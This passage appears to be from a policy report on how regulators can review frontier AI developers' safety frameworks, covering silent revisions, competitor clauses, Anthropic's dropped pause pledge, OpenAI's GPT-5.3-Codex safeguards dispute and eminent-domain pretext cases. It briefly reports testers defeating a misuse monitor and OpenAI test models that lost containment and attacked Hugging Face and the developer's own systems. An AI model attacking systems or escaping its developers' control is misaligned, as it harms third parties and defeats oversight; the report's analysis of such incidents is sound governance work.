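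Companies mentioned weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but they described the weakenings more vaguely. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%.

The people who write these accounts may innocently remember a revision by its themes and overlook individual promises. That would explain why so many changes go unmentioned, but not why the accounts are vague about weakened promises in particular. Zhu thinks the pattern looks more like an organisation advertising what it adds and saying less about what it loosens, but draws no conclusion about intent, since the writers may just be enthusiastic about the new material.

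### A small revision, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2, five weeks after version 3.0. Zhu traced 61 commitments between the two versions and found that 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new. All five material changes appear in the redline Anthropic published, a copy of the text with every edit marked, so the silent revision rate is zero.

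Most companies don't publish redlines, so Zhu also worked out what a reader would have learned without this one, from the short entry in the policy's version history and the list of changes in the document itself. Together, these make three of the five changes clear. The list includes the fourth, to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but doesn't show whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. Neither source includes the fifth, which affects when a model that Anthropic uses only internally needs a risk report.

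The strict rate is therefore (1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. With so few changes, judging one of them differently would move a rate by 20 percentage points, so a regulator should not rank companies on a single small revision.

The redline also has limits. Six of its 15 edits are editorial, such as a new date and version number. A reader still has to work out which of the other nine matter and whether they weaken the framework.

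### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human who made coding decisions. One of Anthropic's Claude models coded the entries first, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. All later reliability checks also used Claude models, some of which did not see the earlier answers. Because these models applied Zhu's rules, their agreement shows that the rules are usable but doesn't establish that they are right. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study. Zhu has published the data and a set of test cases that others could code.

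The models agreed well on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but less on whether the company had announced it. Two further models coded a sample of 50 entries, and their agreement with Zhu about announcements fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of their disagreements were about whether an announcement was complete or partial.

The lenient rate also fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mainly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. A regulator can therefore rely more on the finding that companies seldom explain their changes fully than on any figure for how often they fail to mention changes at all.

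There is no comparable study of other industries, so we don't know whether 64% is unusual. Splitting a promise into three also means that one silent change is counted three times. When Zhu counted by section of the document instead, the strict rate fell to 49%.

Even so, the study exposes a gap in both the Californian and the European rules. SB 53 requires companies to justify a material modification, and the EU code requires them to list how and why the framework changed. A company could satisfy either rule with a line such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive". Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A regulator that can question companies could request such a list without a new law. The EU's AI Office already receives each signatory's update within five business days, so it could compile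 the list itself.

### Permission to relax safeguards when a rival does

OpenAI's clause on less careful competitors lets it lower its safeguards as long as it remains more protective than the other developer and overall risk does not meaningfully increase. Zhu notes that the company announced this change openly in 2025.

Other companies have written similar clauses. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards in such a case, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, the company would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind added a provision in September 2025 that lets it consider how much its model would add to the risk competitors' models already pose.

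Meta's version was less visible. In the text that Stelling and colleagues assessed, a model crossed the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. So if a rival released a model with the same ability, Meta's model could drop out of the strictest category without Meta relaxing a safeguard or announcing anything.

The practical case for these clauses is that a company's safeguards prevent less harm once a rival offers the same capability without them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

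However, a second source of a dangerous capability makes the first harder to deal with. A government might persuade the careless company to fix its model, but other companies might have relaxed their own safeguards in the meantime. Each could truthfully have said that it was adding little to the existing risk. Experts consulted by the Future of Life Institute fear that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

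The effect of a clause that lets a developer weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor depends on its wording. Suppose company A's safeguards rate nine out of ten and company B's rate six, and each company's clause requires it to remain more protective than the other. A could drop to seven, but B could not then use its clause to drop further, because it is already less protective than A, so the two would not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. If a third company then released a comparable model with safeguards rated two, A could drop to three. The least careful developer would in effect set the limit, unless A concluded that the change would meaningfully increase overall risk. Under OpenAI's clause, OpenAI itself makes that judgment.

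If a framework has a clause that lets the company lower a safeguard because a rival has released a comparable model, a reviewer should check who decides that the model is comparable, what evidence they need, and whether the company gives notice before it lowers the safeguard or only afterwards. The clause should also state when the safeguard returns, for instance if the rival withdraws its model.

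When a clause lets a developer change its framework in response to a rival's release, the timing of the change reveals little about pretext, because the release gives the developer a safety reason and a commercial reason at the same time.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. The company dropped its unilateral pledge in February 2026, but Zhu traces an earlier retreat to October 2024. That month, Anthropic replaced the general commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately put the required safeguards in place. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision.

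Until 2026, Anthropic still had a narrower promise in place to pause training if a model became as capable as one that required stronger security, and to wait until it had that security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, makes delay depend on whether the company is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

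Marked up as described above, the new promise has a clear actor and a real consequence, but outsiders can hardly check its trigger. The clause does not define "soon" in months or give a way to measure a significant lead, and much of the evidence about competitors' unreleased models will be secret. If several companies are only months apart, the duty may never apply. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still contains an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

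Anthropic acknowledged the role of competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement to Business Insider that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic described the new commitments as "difficult but still achievable" and said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher capability levels.

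That timing can count for or against the company. Anthropic told the public about the change before it had to keep the old promise, when it could have waited and then broken the promise. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge before finding out how much a pause would hurt.

thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. An expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". On the other side, every framework that METR compared sets out how the company will revise it, so readers had notice that the promises could change. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* even disagreed about whether earlier writing on if-then commitments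 had implied that a company would pause alone. Revising a promise by the proper procedure is different from breaking it. Still, a promise that a company can revise whenever it becomes inconvenient gives the public little protection in exactly those circumstances.

Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's extensive public reasoning with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's revision contained 86 material changes, but Zhu found that the company's explanation, at more than 14,000 words, did not fully identify 58 of them, including 27 that it did not mention at all. For example, Anthropic had promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it dropped that promise without comment. It also moved promises about security audits to a separate compliance document, but its explanation did not connect that document with the promises. Anthropic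 published a redline for the previous revision and for every one since, but not for this one.

### Why a weaker promise does not prove pretext

A company may weaken a promise because the promise was bad. In June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty in the MASK test with a general standard of acceptable risk. Zhu reasonably counts this as a weakening, because outsiders can no longer check a number. But the old limit was so loose that the public may have lost very little.

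The law can also lead companies to weaken the text of their frameworks. In 2026, Microsoft reduced how often it promised to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to every twelve, saying this was to align with "regulatory obligations". California requires a review once a year. A company that does only the legal minimum may disappoint people, but it isn't concealing its reasons. SB 53's penalties also give companies a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones, as explained earlier, even if their safety teams keep doing the same work.

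Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for the decision on its pledge, so a regulator who found that competition had influenced the decision would have learned nothing new. To charge Anthropic with pretext, the regulator would have to claim that the company did not really believe a careful developer does more good by staying at the frontier, and used that argument to protect its sales. The regulator could not determine from the text of the policy whether this was true.

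Comparing versions of a framework can also miss a pretext. If a company tightens its access rules to keep its strongest model away from a competitor, a reviewer will correctly record the new wording as stronger without detecting the motive.

A revision can show a regulator where to ask questions. Suspicion is more reasonable if a company loosens a promise shortly before it would have had to keep it, fails to mention the change, or gives a reason that applies equally to promises it left unchanged. Suppose a developer drops outside testing because it considers outside testers unreliable, but still quotes the same testers' favourable results when it launches products. The regulator should ask why the developer relies on those results in its advertising if it considers the testers unreliable.

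xAI's first full framework raises this kind of question. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber ability. The final framework followed in August without those thresholds, and xAI published no account of the changes. The company may have removed them because its own model had crossed them. It may also have decided months earlier that they were too low to indicate real danger, which is a normal thing to learn from a draft. Dated records from before the Grok 4 tests could distinguish between the two, and a regulator with the power to demand documents should ask for them.

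## Checking whether the developer follows its framework

A regulator usually needs the company's own records to find out whether the company kept the promises in its framework. This check, called a compliance review, takes less technical skill than judging the framework itself, because much of the work is putting documents in date order.

### From a promise to a dated record

The reviewer chooses one commitment from the framework and finds an event that should have triggered it, such as a test result or a launch. The reviewer then obtains staff's records from the time and checks whether they completed the required step before the decision it was meant to govern. A safety assessment that staff finish the day after a launch can't have influenced the launch.

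xAI's limit on dishonesty, a score of 50% on the MASK test, makes an easy example. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing that limit in August 2025, with a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A reviewer would look for that exception in the framework. If it wasn't there, the reviewer would ask for a record showing that xAI had adopted it before the release.

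It can be harder to decide whether anything triggered the promise. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, then added that Google had run further safety evaluations. A regulator could tell from the test logs whether Google ran them before the launch.

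The reviewer also has to choose the right document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher, relying on tracking by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes it as much thinner than the company's main policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk tiers. OpenAI also has a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses a measure of harm like California's. A company that breaks a promise in its other policy may have misled the public but has not necessarily broken the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

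Reviewers should look hardest at decisions that a trigger was *not* met, because those decisions let a company continue without doing anything more. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. But if another company gave in to that pressure, a reviewer who examined only the models the company had rated dangerous would not notice.

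### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the launch's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model had passed all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one, which simulates attacks on computer networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High level, but said it could not rule it out.

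Under the Preparedness Framework, a High cyber rating calls for security controls and safeguards against misuse by customers. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model on a large scale internally. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research, and is more likely to succeed if it is good at hacking.

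Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking both its framework and SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI did not claim to have put them in place, and it conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard, because it did not work in real time. Instead, OpenAI argued that the framework did not require these safeguards for this model. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked.

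Most people who rejected this reading did so after the dispute had begun. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. An earlier critique of the April 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is better evidence because it was written before there was an accusation to prove. It listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but added "probably". The Midas Project's reading therefore seems more natural, although the clause was not perfectly clear.

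Even if the framework contained the second condition, OpenAI had weak grounds for saying that the model did not meet it. The company admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgment of internal experts. Federal testers had seen the model keep finding new results after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI itself wrote that its network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In OpenAI's favor, the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

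OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two capabilities in opposite ways. It applied the High rating because it could not rule out dangerous cyber capability, but it left out the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. It might have had a good reason for the difference, and a reviewer should ask for it.

The relevant trigger here is large-scale internal use, which may have started well before the public launch. A reviewer would need to know when staff began using the model widely, when the Safety Advisory Group rated it High, and what the group's minutes record about autonomy. OpenAI's account becomes much more believable if the group applied the autonomy condition before approving internal use, but looks more like an excuse if the condition first appeared in a draft of the system card. OpenAI wrote in the card that it "recently realized" the wording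 was ambiguous, which is compatible with either an honest drafting mistake or a search for a way to avoid the requirement.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. His office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. On November 16, he sued OpenAI over its testing of experimental models, including the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders, and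 the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

The lawsuit also suggests that the records can be hard to get. Bonta had served a subpoena on September 30. He alleges that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. According to the CBS News report *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

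### Who should bear the cost of ambiguity

The rule that courts apply to unclear insurance policies is a general rule of contract law. If a term still has two reasonable meanings after a court has tried the usual methods of interpretation, the court prefers the meaning that is worse for the party who wrote it. The reason is that the writer could have prevented the confusion and, without the rule, might profit from causing it. California's Civil Code contains a version of this rule.

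Under that rule, OpenAI would probably lose the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the rule would favour the reading that required the safeguards if the clause was ambiguous. OpenAI could win only by showing that its own reading was the only reasonable one, which is difficult after calling the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI could also have easily fixed the problem by openly adding the autonomy condition to its framework before relying on it. The company knew about the ambiguity by launch day at the latest, and SB 53 allowed it to amend the framework. Critics could then have argued about whether the condition was wise. The Midas Project similarly said that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

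However, a safety framework differs from a contract. Nobody negotiated it with OpenAI, and a developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty under SB 53, whereas breaking a contract usually means compensating the other side. Courts traditionally read unclear penal laws in favour of the accused, because people should be able to know what the law forbids. A company that wrote the rule itself has a weaker claim to that protection, but it could still be penalised for its staff's honest drafting mistakes.

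Reading ambiguous clauses against the developer that wrote them might also change what developers write. A developer worried about this rule could replace its ambiguous promises with discretionary ones, such as "leadership may delay the release as appropriate", which the rule wouldn't affect because they clearly leave the choice to the company. The public would then have less protection, although legislators could at least see how little the company was promising.

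The rule also needs care when a framework restricts customers. Reading such a clause against the developer would narrow the restriction, which could remove a safeguard the public needs.

A regulator could read an unclear safety promise against the developer when deciding how far to trust it or what it must do from now on. Before seeking a penalty, the regulator should also have evidence that the developer knew about the ambiguity or chose its reading because of the launch. Under this approach, OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards or amend its framework, but whether it paid a penalty would depend on its internal records.

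### Arranging an outside review

No independent body currently settles such disputes before a release. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that developers hire outsiders to check whether the developers follow their own frameworks. The paper mainly addresses companies that volunteer for a review, so the reviews it describes range from very light to thorough.

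| Design choice | Lightest version | Most thorough version |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in AI and other technical fields |
| Access | Mainly public documents, organisation charts, board minutes and interviews with executives | Also internal reports, staff interviews, messages, system logs and tests of the model |
| Method | Grade each promise as written | Turn the promises into an extensive set of specific checks |
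| How often | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | A summary of the findings, with more detail for governments, industry bodies and business customers |
| If the company broke a promise | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |

The lightest review would have revealed little about GPT-5.3-Codex. Board minutes might show that OpenAI's leaders approved the launch, but probably not whether anyone had discussed autonomy. Internal reports and approval emails would be more useful. Showing them to outsiders risks leaks, but companies can reduce that risk by using supervised reading rooms and logging every file the reviewer opens. Reviewing this dispute would not require access to the model's weights.

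Turning promises into specific checks can expose ambiguities early. In one of the paper's examples, a company wants its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, to stay accurate after release. The checks include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter. If OpenAI had written such checks for its misalignment clause, it would have had to specify whether autonomy was a condition, and to do so before a launch depended on the answer.

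Choosing a reviewer is harder. Accounting firms know how to conduct compliance reviews but have little experience with frontier AI, while evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI but have little experience with compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues, whose employers include METR, suggest combining the two. But they also advise companies to avoid reviewers who sell them other services, including model evaluations. Apollo tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, so it would have a conflict of interest in reviewing OpenAI's testing. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because few firms have the necessary skills.

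According to the paper, the developer would pay the reviewer. Auditors can be lenient because they want to keep large clients, although a firm that depends on its reputation also has a reason to be strict. A regulator that could require reviews might choose the reviewer for a fixed term that the developer cannot end early, while still letting the developer pay.

Even in the thorough version, reviews happen only once a year. When a release moves as fast as Astra's did, which can happen, an annual review would often find a broken promise only after the model was public. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by events such as a planned release. Staff tend to behave better when they expect a review, and this is most useful just before a risky decision. Developers will probably resist because the review could delay their launch. A regulator could add to the annual review a short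 one whenever a developer rates a model as dangerous but decides that one of the usual safeguards does not apply.

The evidence that reviews improve compliance comes from auditing in other fields. At AI developers, employees may hide problems from a reviewer if they fear retaliation or want a launch to go ahead. Private interviews and whistleblower protection can help. The reviewer should also write the public summary, since a company that writes its own can leave out the worst findings.

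### The Justice Department's three questions

A developer can keep most of its individual promises and still have a weak system for keeping them. American prosecutors have to judge such systems when they decide whether to charge a company with a crime and what penalty to seek. The US Justice Department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, tells them to ask three questions:

1. Is the compliance programme well designed?
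2. Does it have the resources and authority it needs to work?
3. Does it work in practice?

If OpenAI's reading of the misalignment clause is correct, the clause was badly designed, because the company made a safeguard depend on an ability it could not measure reliably.

A regulator could ask how much time and computing power the safety team had, and whether anyone on it could delay a launch. OpenAI built monitoring that covered all internal use of its Codex software in standard configurations, which must have taken considerable effort. But the people responsible for the safeguards also need the authority to stop internal use if monitoring is not enough.

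The regulator cannot judge from documents alone whether a programme works in practice. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex included an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests. Testers working with earlier models spent 1,375 hours looking for general ways past it and found six that worked on every test request. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. It succeeded on about 78% of the test requests with up to 200 attempts at each.

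OpenAI published these results and judged the remaining risk low enough, partly because it expected to detect users who got through. It appears to have followed its process, so a compliance review might find nothing wrong. A regulator using the Justice Department's third question would also ask how many such users OpenAI had caught since the launch, how quickly it had acted, and how many it had learned about only from someone outside the company.

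Prosecutors usually ask these questions after something has gone wrong, when they have an incident to study and the power to demand evidence. A regulator who asks them before any harm occurs has less information. Under the guidance, misconduct doesn't by itself prove that a programme was bad, since no programme can prevent every violation.

### When no promise or reporting duty applies

A developer can have a serious accident without clearly breaking its framework. OpenAI's misalignment safeguards cover large-scale internal deployment, but the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test. The framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, but it was unclear whether these models had reached it. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) reports that several safety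 experts thought they had. The Midas Project's founder agreed, but pointed out that the definition of Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough.

The attack also triggered no reporting duty under SB 53, as The Next Web explains in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico. Under the Act, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack didn't kill or injure anyone. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. But Bonta alleges that the company has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and has publicly disclosed only 27.

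In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI's proposal defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not an attack on the developer's own systems, which Bonta alleges OpenAI's agents also carried out. The cybersecurity requirement might still help prevent such an attack.

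Calvin welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. Others were more suspicious. OpenAI had opposed an earlier California safety bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it, and it made its request in the last days of the legislative session. Pranav Dixit, a Business Insider journalist, noted that the company could present its unreleased models as frighteningly capable and then take credit for slowing them down.

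OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models during training if the amendments failed. It could make that commitment binding without a new law by adding the monitoring to its own framework. A regulator could ask why it has not.

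## Looking for private favouritism behind a public plan

A developer can write a promise into its safety framework to hurt a competitor and still keep every promise in it. Courts face a similar problem when a government says it is taking land for a public purpose but may be doing so to help a favoured company.

Eminent domain is the government's power to take land. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" and to take land only for "public use". A city can make a farmer sell a field for a road, but it can't take one person's house just to give it to someone else, even if it pays the full price.

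The difficult cases are those where a city gives land to a private company because it expects the company to create jobs. The company is almost certain to gain, whether or not the public does. If courts accepted every promise of jobs, a company with friends on the council could get whatever land it wanted.

### The plan for New London

A naval facility that had employed over 1,500 people in New London, Connecticut, closed in 1996, and two years later the city's unemployment rate was nearly double the state's, according to the court opinion published by FindLaw. A private non-profit body, the New London Development Corporation, planned the city's recovery. In February 1998, the drug company Pfizer announced that it would build a $300 million research centre next to the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood. The development corporation held neighbourhood meetings, obtained state approval and drew up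 a plan for 90 acres, with a hotel, about 80 homes, offices, shops and a riverside walk. The city council approved the plan in January 2000.

Most owners in the area agreed to sell, but nine refused. One was Susette Kelo, who had improved her house and prized its view of the water. Another, Wilhelmina Dery, had lived in hers since she was born in 1918. The city wanted the nine owners' houses only because of their location, and nobody claimed that they were in poor condition.

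In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the owners by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a "public use" can be any public purpose, including economic development. He deferred to the city's judgment because it had a comprehensive plan and had deliberated thoroughly before adopting it. The owners wanted the city to show with "reasonable certainty" that the promised benefits would follow, but Stevens refused to make federal courts judge whether such plans would work.

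However, Stevens wrote that a city may not use "the mere pretext of a public purpose" to give someone a private benefit. He saw no sign of that in New London. The trial judge and every member of Connecticut's Supreme Court had found no evidence of an improper purpose. When the city adopted the plan, it also didn't know which companies would occupy the new buildings, so it was hard to argue that it had taken the land to benefit a particular company. Stevens added that a transfer from one owner to another outside any wider plan would raise suspicion, but he did not explain how a court should identify a pretext.

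### Why Justice Kennedy trusted the city

Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority but wrote separately about favouritism. He would have courts start by presuming that the government acted reasonably and for a public purpose. If the owners make a plausible accusation of favouritism, the court should take it seriously and review the record. The court should strike down the taking if the evidence clearly shows an intention to favour a particular private party, with "only incidental or pretextual public benefits".

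Several circumstances persuaded Kennedy that New London's plan passed this test:

- The city had a serious economic problem, and officials knew about it.
- The taking was part of a comprehensive plan to deal with that problem.
- The expected public benefits were more than trivial.
- The state had committed substantial public money before most of the private beneficiaries were known.
- Officials had reviewed a variety of plans and chosen a developer from a group of applicants.
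- Nobody had yet rented the planned offices, so most of the companies that would gain were still unknown.
- The city had followed elaborate procedures, which left a record that a court could examine.

Pfizer was the obvious exception, since the city knew it would benefit from the plan. The trial judge had heard testimony from city officials and company officers and read their communications with each other. He concluded that the city's main motive was to take advantage of Pfizer's arrival, not to benefit Pfizer. A government can therefore know that a company will profit from its plan, and even count on it, without acting on a pretext.

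Justice Kennedy left open a stricter rule for some takings, under which courts might presume an improper purpose if a transfer was especially suspicious, the procedure was prone to abuse, or the supposed benefits were trivial or implausible. SCOTUSblog's *Kennedy* argues that his concurrence may in some sense be controlling, because the city needed his vote. The District of Columbia's highest court disagreed, because Justice Kennedy had also joined Stevens's opinion, which therefore had five votes without the concurrence.

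The plan went badly. In *Your Castle, Their Plans*, an opinion column critical of the decision, Rogers (2026) reports that Pfizer left in 2009 and that the site stood vacant for years. Building began only between 2022 and 2024, after a request for tax breaks.

That failure shows the risk of deferring to a government's predictions, though it doesn't show that the city lied about its purpose, since honest plans also fail. A study of 29 years of takings in New York City found no measurable gains in employment or business growth from takings meant to promote economic development, according to Claeys, Schleicher and Somin, in *Introduction to the Yale Journal on Regulation Symposium*. A regulator reviewing a safety framework has less reason than the Supreme Court did to avoid asking whether a measure will work, because judging safeguards is usually part of the regulator's job.

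### How lower courts look for pretext

Claeys and colleagues count at least five approaches to pretext that lower courts have developed since 2005. In an earlier survey, *The Judicial Reaction to Kelo* (2011), Somin, a law professor who opposes the decision, describes four tests and a group of rulings that hardly test for pretext.

Some courts look for the government's real intention. In *Middletown Township v. Lands of Stone* (2007), a Pennsylvania township took land under a law that allowed this only for recreation. The state's Supreme Court held that recreation had to be the township's true purpose, and ruled against it. The court also said that a well-developed plan would be significant proof of that purpose, so even a test of intention can depend on what officials prepared beforehand.

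Other courts compare the public benefit with the private one. In *Franco v. National Capital Revitalization Corp.* (2007), the District of Columbia's highest court sent the case back and told the lower courts to focus mainly on the benefits the public hoped to gain. Under this approach, an owner may win if the public benefit is only incidental.

The quality of the planning mattered in *Rhode Island Economic Development Corp. v. The Parking Co.* (2006), a dispute over an airport garage. The state's Supreme Court contrasted the agency's approach with New London's "exhaustive preparatory efforts" and ruled against the agency. But a taking can be improper even when it is part of a good plan. In 2001, a federal court stopped the city of Lancaster, California, from taking a discount shop's premises for its larger neighbour, Costco. Although the city had acted under an established redevelopment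 plan, the court found that its only aim was to transfer property from one company to another. Similarly, a thorough safety framework can contain one clause aimed at a competitor.

Finally, a court may ask whether the government knew who would benefit. In *Carole Media v. New Jersey Transit* (2008), a transit agency ended a company's licences to advertise on the agency's billboards so that it could offer new ones to the highest bidder. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, largely because the agency did not know who would win. Somin points out that, whoever won the bidding, another company, All Vision, would earn fees for organising it and managing the billboards until they were sold. He believes the New London case had the same problem, because Pfizer lobbied for the takings and expected to benefit without owning the land.

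In *Didden v. Village of Port Chester* (2006), a New York village had given a developer broad power over a redevelopment area where two landowners wanted to build a pharmacy. By Somin's account, the developer demanded $800,000 or a half share in the business and threatened to have their land condemned. They refused, and the village began to take the land the next day. The federal appeals court for New York still ruled for the village. If courts defer this much, a ban on pretext gives owners very little protection.

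### A park built to stop a shop

The same appeals court later considered a case in which the government seemed to be trying to stop someone rather than help anyone. Ben and Hank Brinkmann planned to build a hardware store in Southold, on Long Island. When residents worried about traffic, the brothers paid for a study, which found that the store would not cause a problem. The town then demanded another study, tried to buy the site, and stopped issuing building permits in the area. It twice extended that ban, although the county had found no evidence to support it. In September 2020, the town authorised taking the land for a park with no significant facilities.

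Jacobs (2024), writing for a two-judge majority in *Brinkmann v. Town of Southold, New York*, ruled for the town. He accepted that the brothers' allegations could support a finding of pretext, but held that this made no difference. In his view, the Supreme Court had forbidden only pretexts that hide a *private* use, and a park open to everyone is public whatever the town's reasons for creating it. Judges would also struggle to establish the motives of a whole town council, since one member might dislike the store and another might want more open space.

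Judge Steven Menashi dissented, arguing that thwarting a lawful use of land is not a public purpose and that courts can infer purpose from what officials did without reading their minds. He also noted that nothing required Southold to keep the park for any length of time. Connecticut's Supreme Court had taken a similar view in 2010, when it upheld a jury's finding that a town had taken land in bad faith. The town said it wanted playing fields and an environmental clean-up, but its real aim was to prevent a housing development.

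A regulator may face a similar disagreement over an AI restriction. Under Jacobs's reasoning, a safeguard that really protects the public would be acceptable even if the developer adopted it to stop a competitor. That makes sense while the danger lasts, because removing a useful safeguard would punish the public for the developer's motives. But the motive still matters, as in Menashi's point about the park, because it affects how long the safeguard will last. The regulator could leave the safeguard in place but ask for a date on which the developer must justify it again.

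The Supreme Court declined to hear the Brinkmanns' appeal on October 21, 2024 (SCOTUSblog, *Brinkmann v. Town of Southold, New York*, 2024). Justices Clarence Thomas, Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh wanted to take the case, but four votes were required, according to *Supreme Court Rejects Eminent Domain Case* (2024), a statement from the brothers' lawyers at the Institute for Justice. When the Court refused another appeal, *Eychaner v. Chicago*, in 2021, Thomas called the New London decision "wrong the day it was decided".

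In March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a clearer case of a known beneficiary, according to the Institute for Justice's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to Infamous Kelo Eminent Domain Decision* (2025). Bowers Development had a contract to buy land near a hospital in Utica, New York, for a medical office building. Central Utica Building, which planned medical offices next door, asked a public agency to take the site and give it to Central Utica for a parking lot. The agency did so, according to Inside Investigator's *SCOTUS declines Kelo challenge*. The refusal doesn't mean the Court approves of the result, but it leaves lower courts without an agreed test.

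States can set stricter limits on takings than the federal Constitution does. Forty-five have passed laws in response to the New London decision, though Somin considered most of them weak, with Virginia's an exception. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, describes a ruling by Virginia's Supreme Court that broadband companies could not take space across a railway's land, because the state's constitution now limits takings for private companies. A legislature could likewise set a stricter standard for AI restrictions than a court would on its own.

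### Questions for a developer

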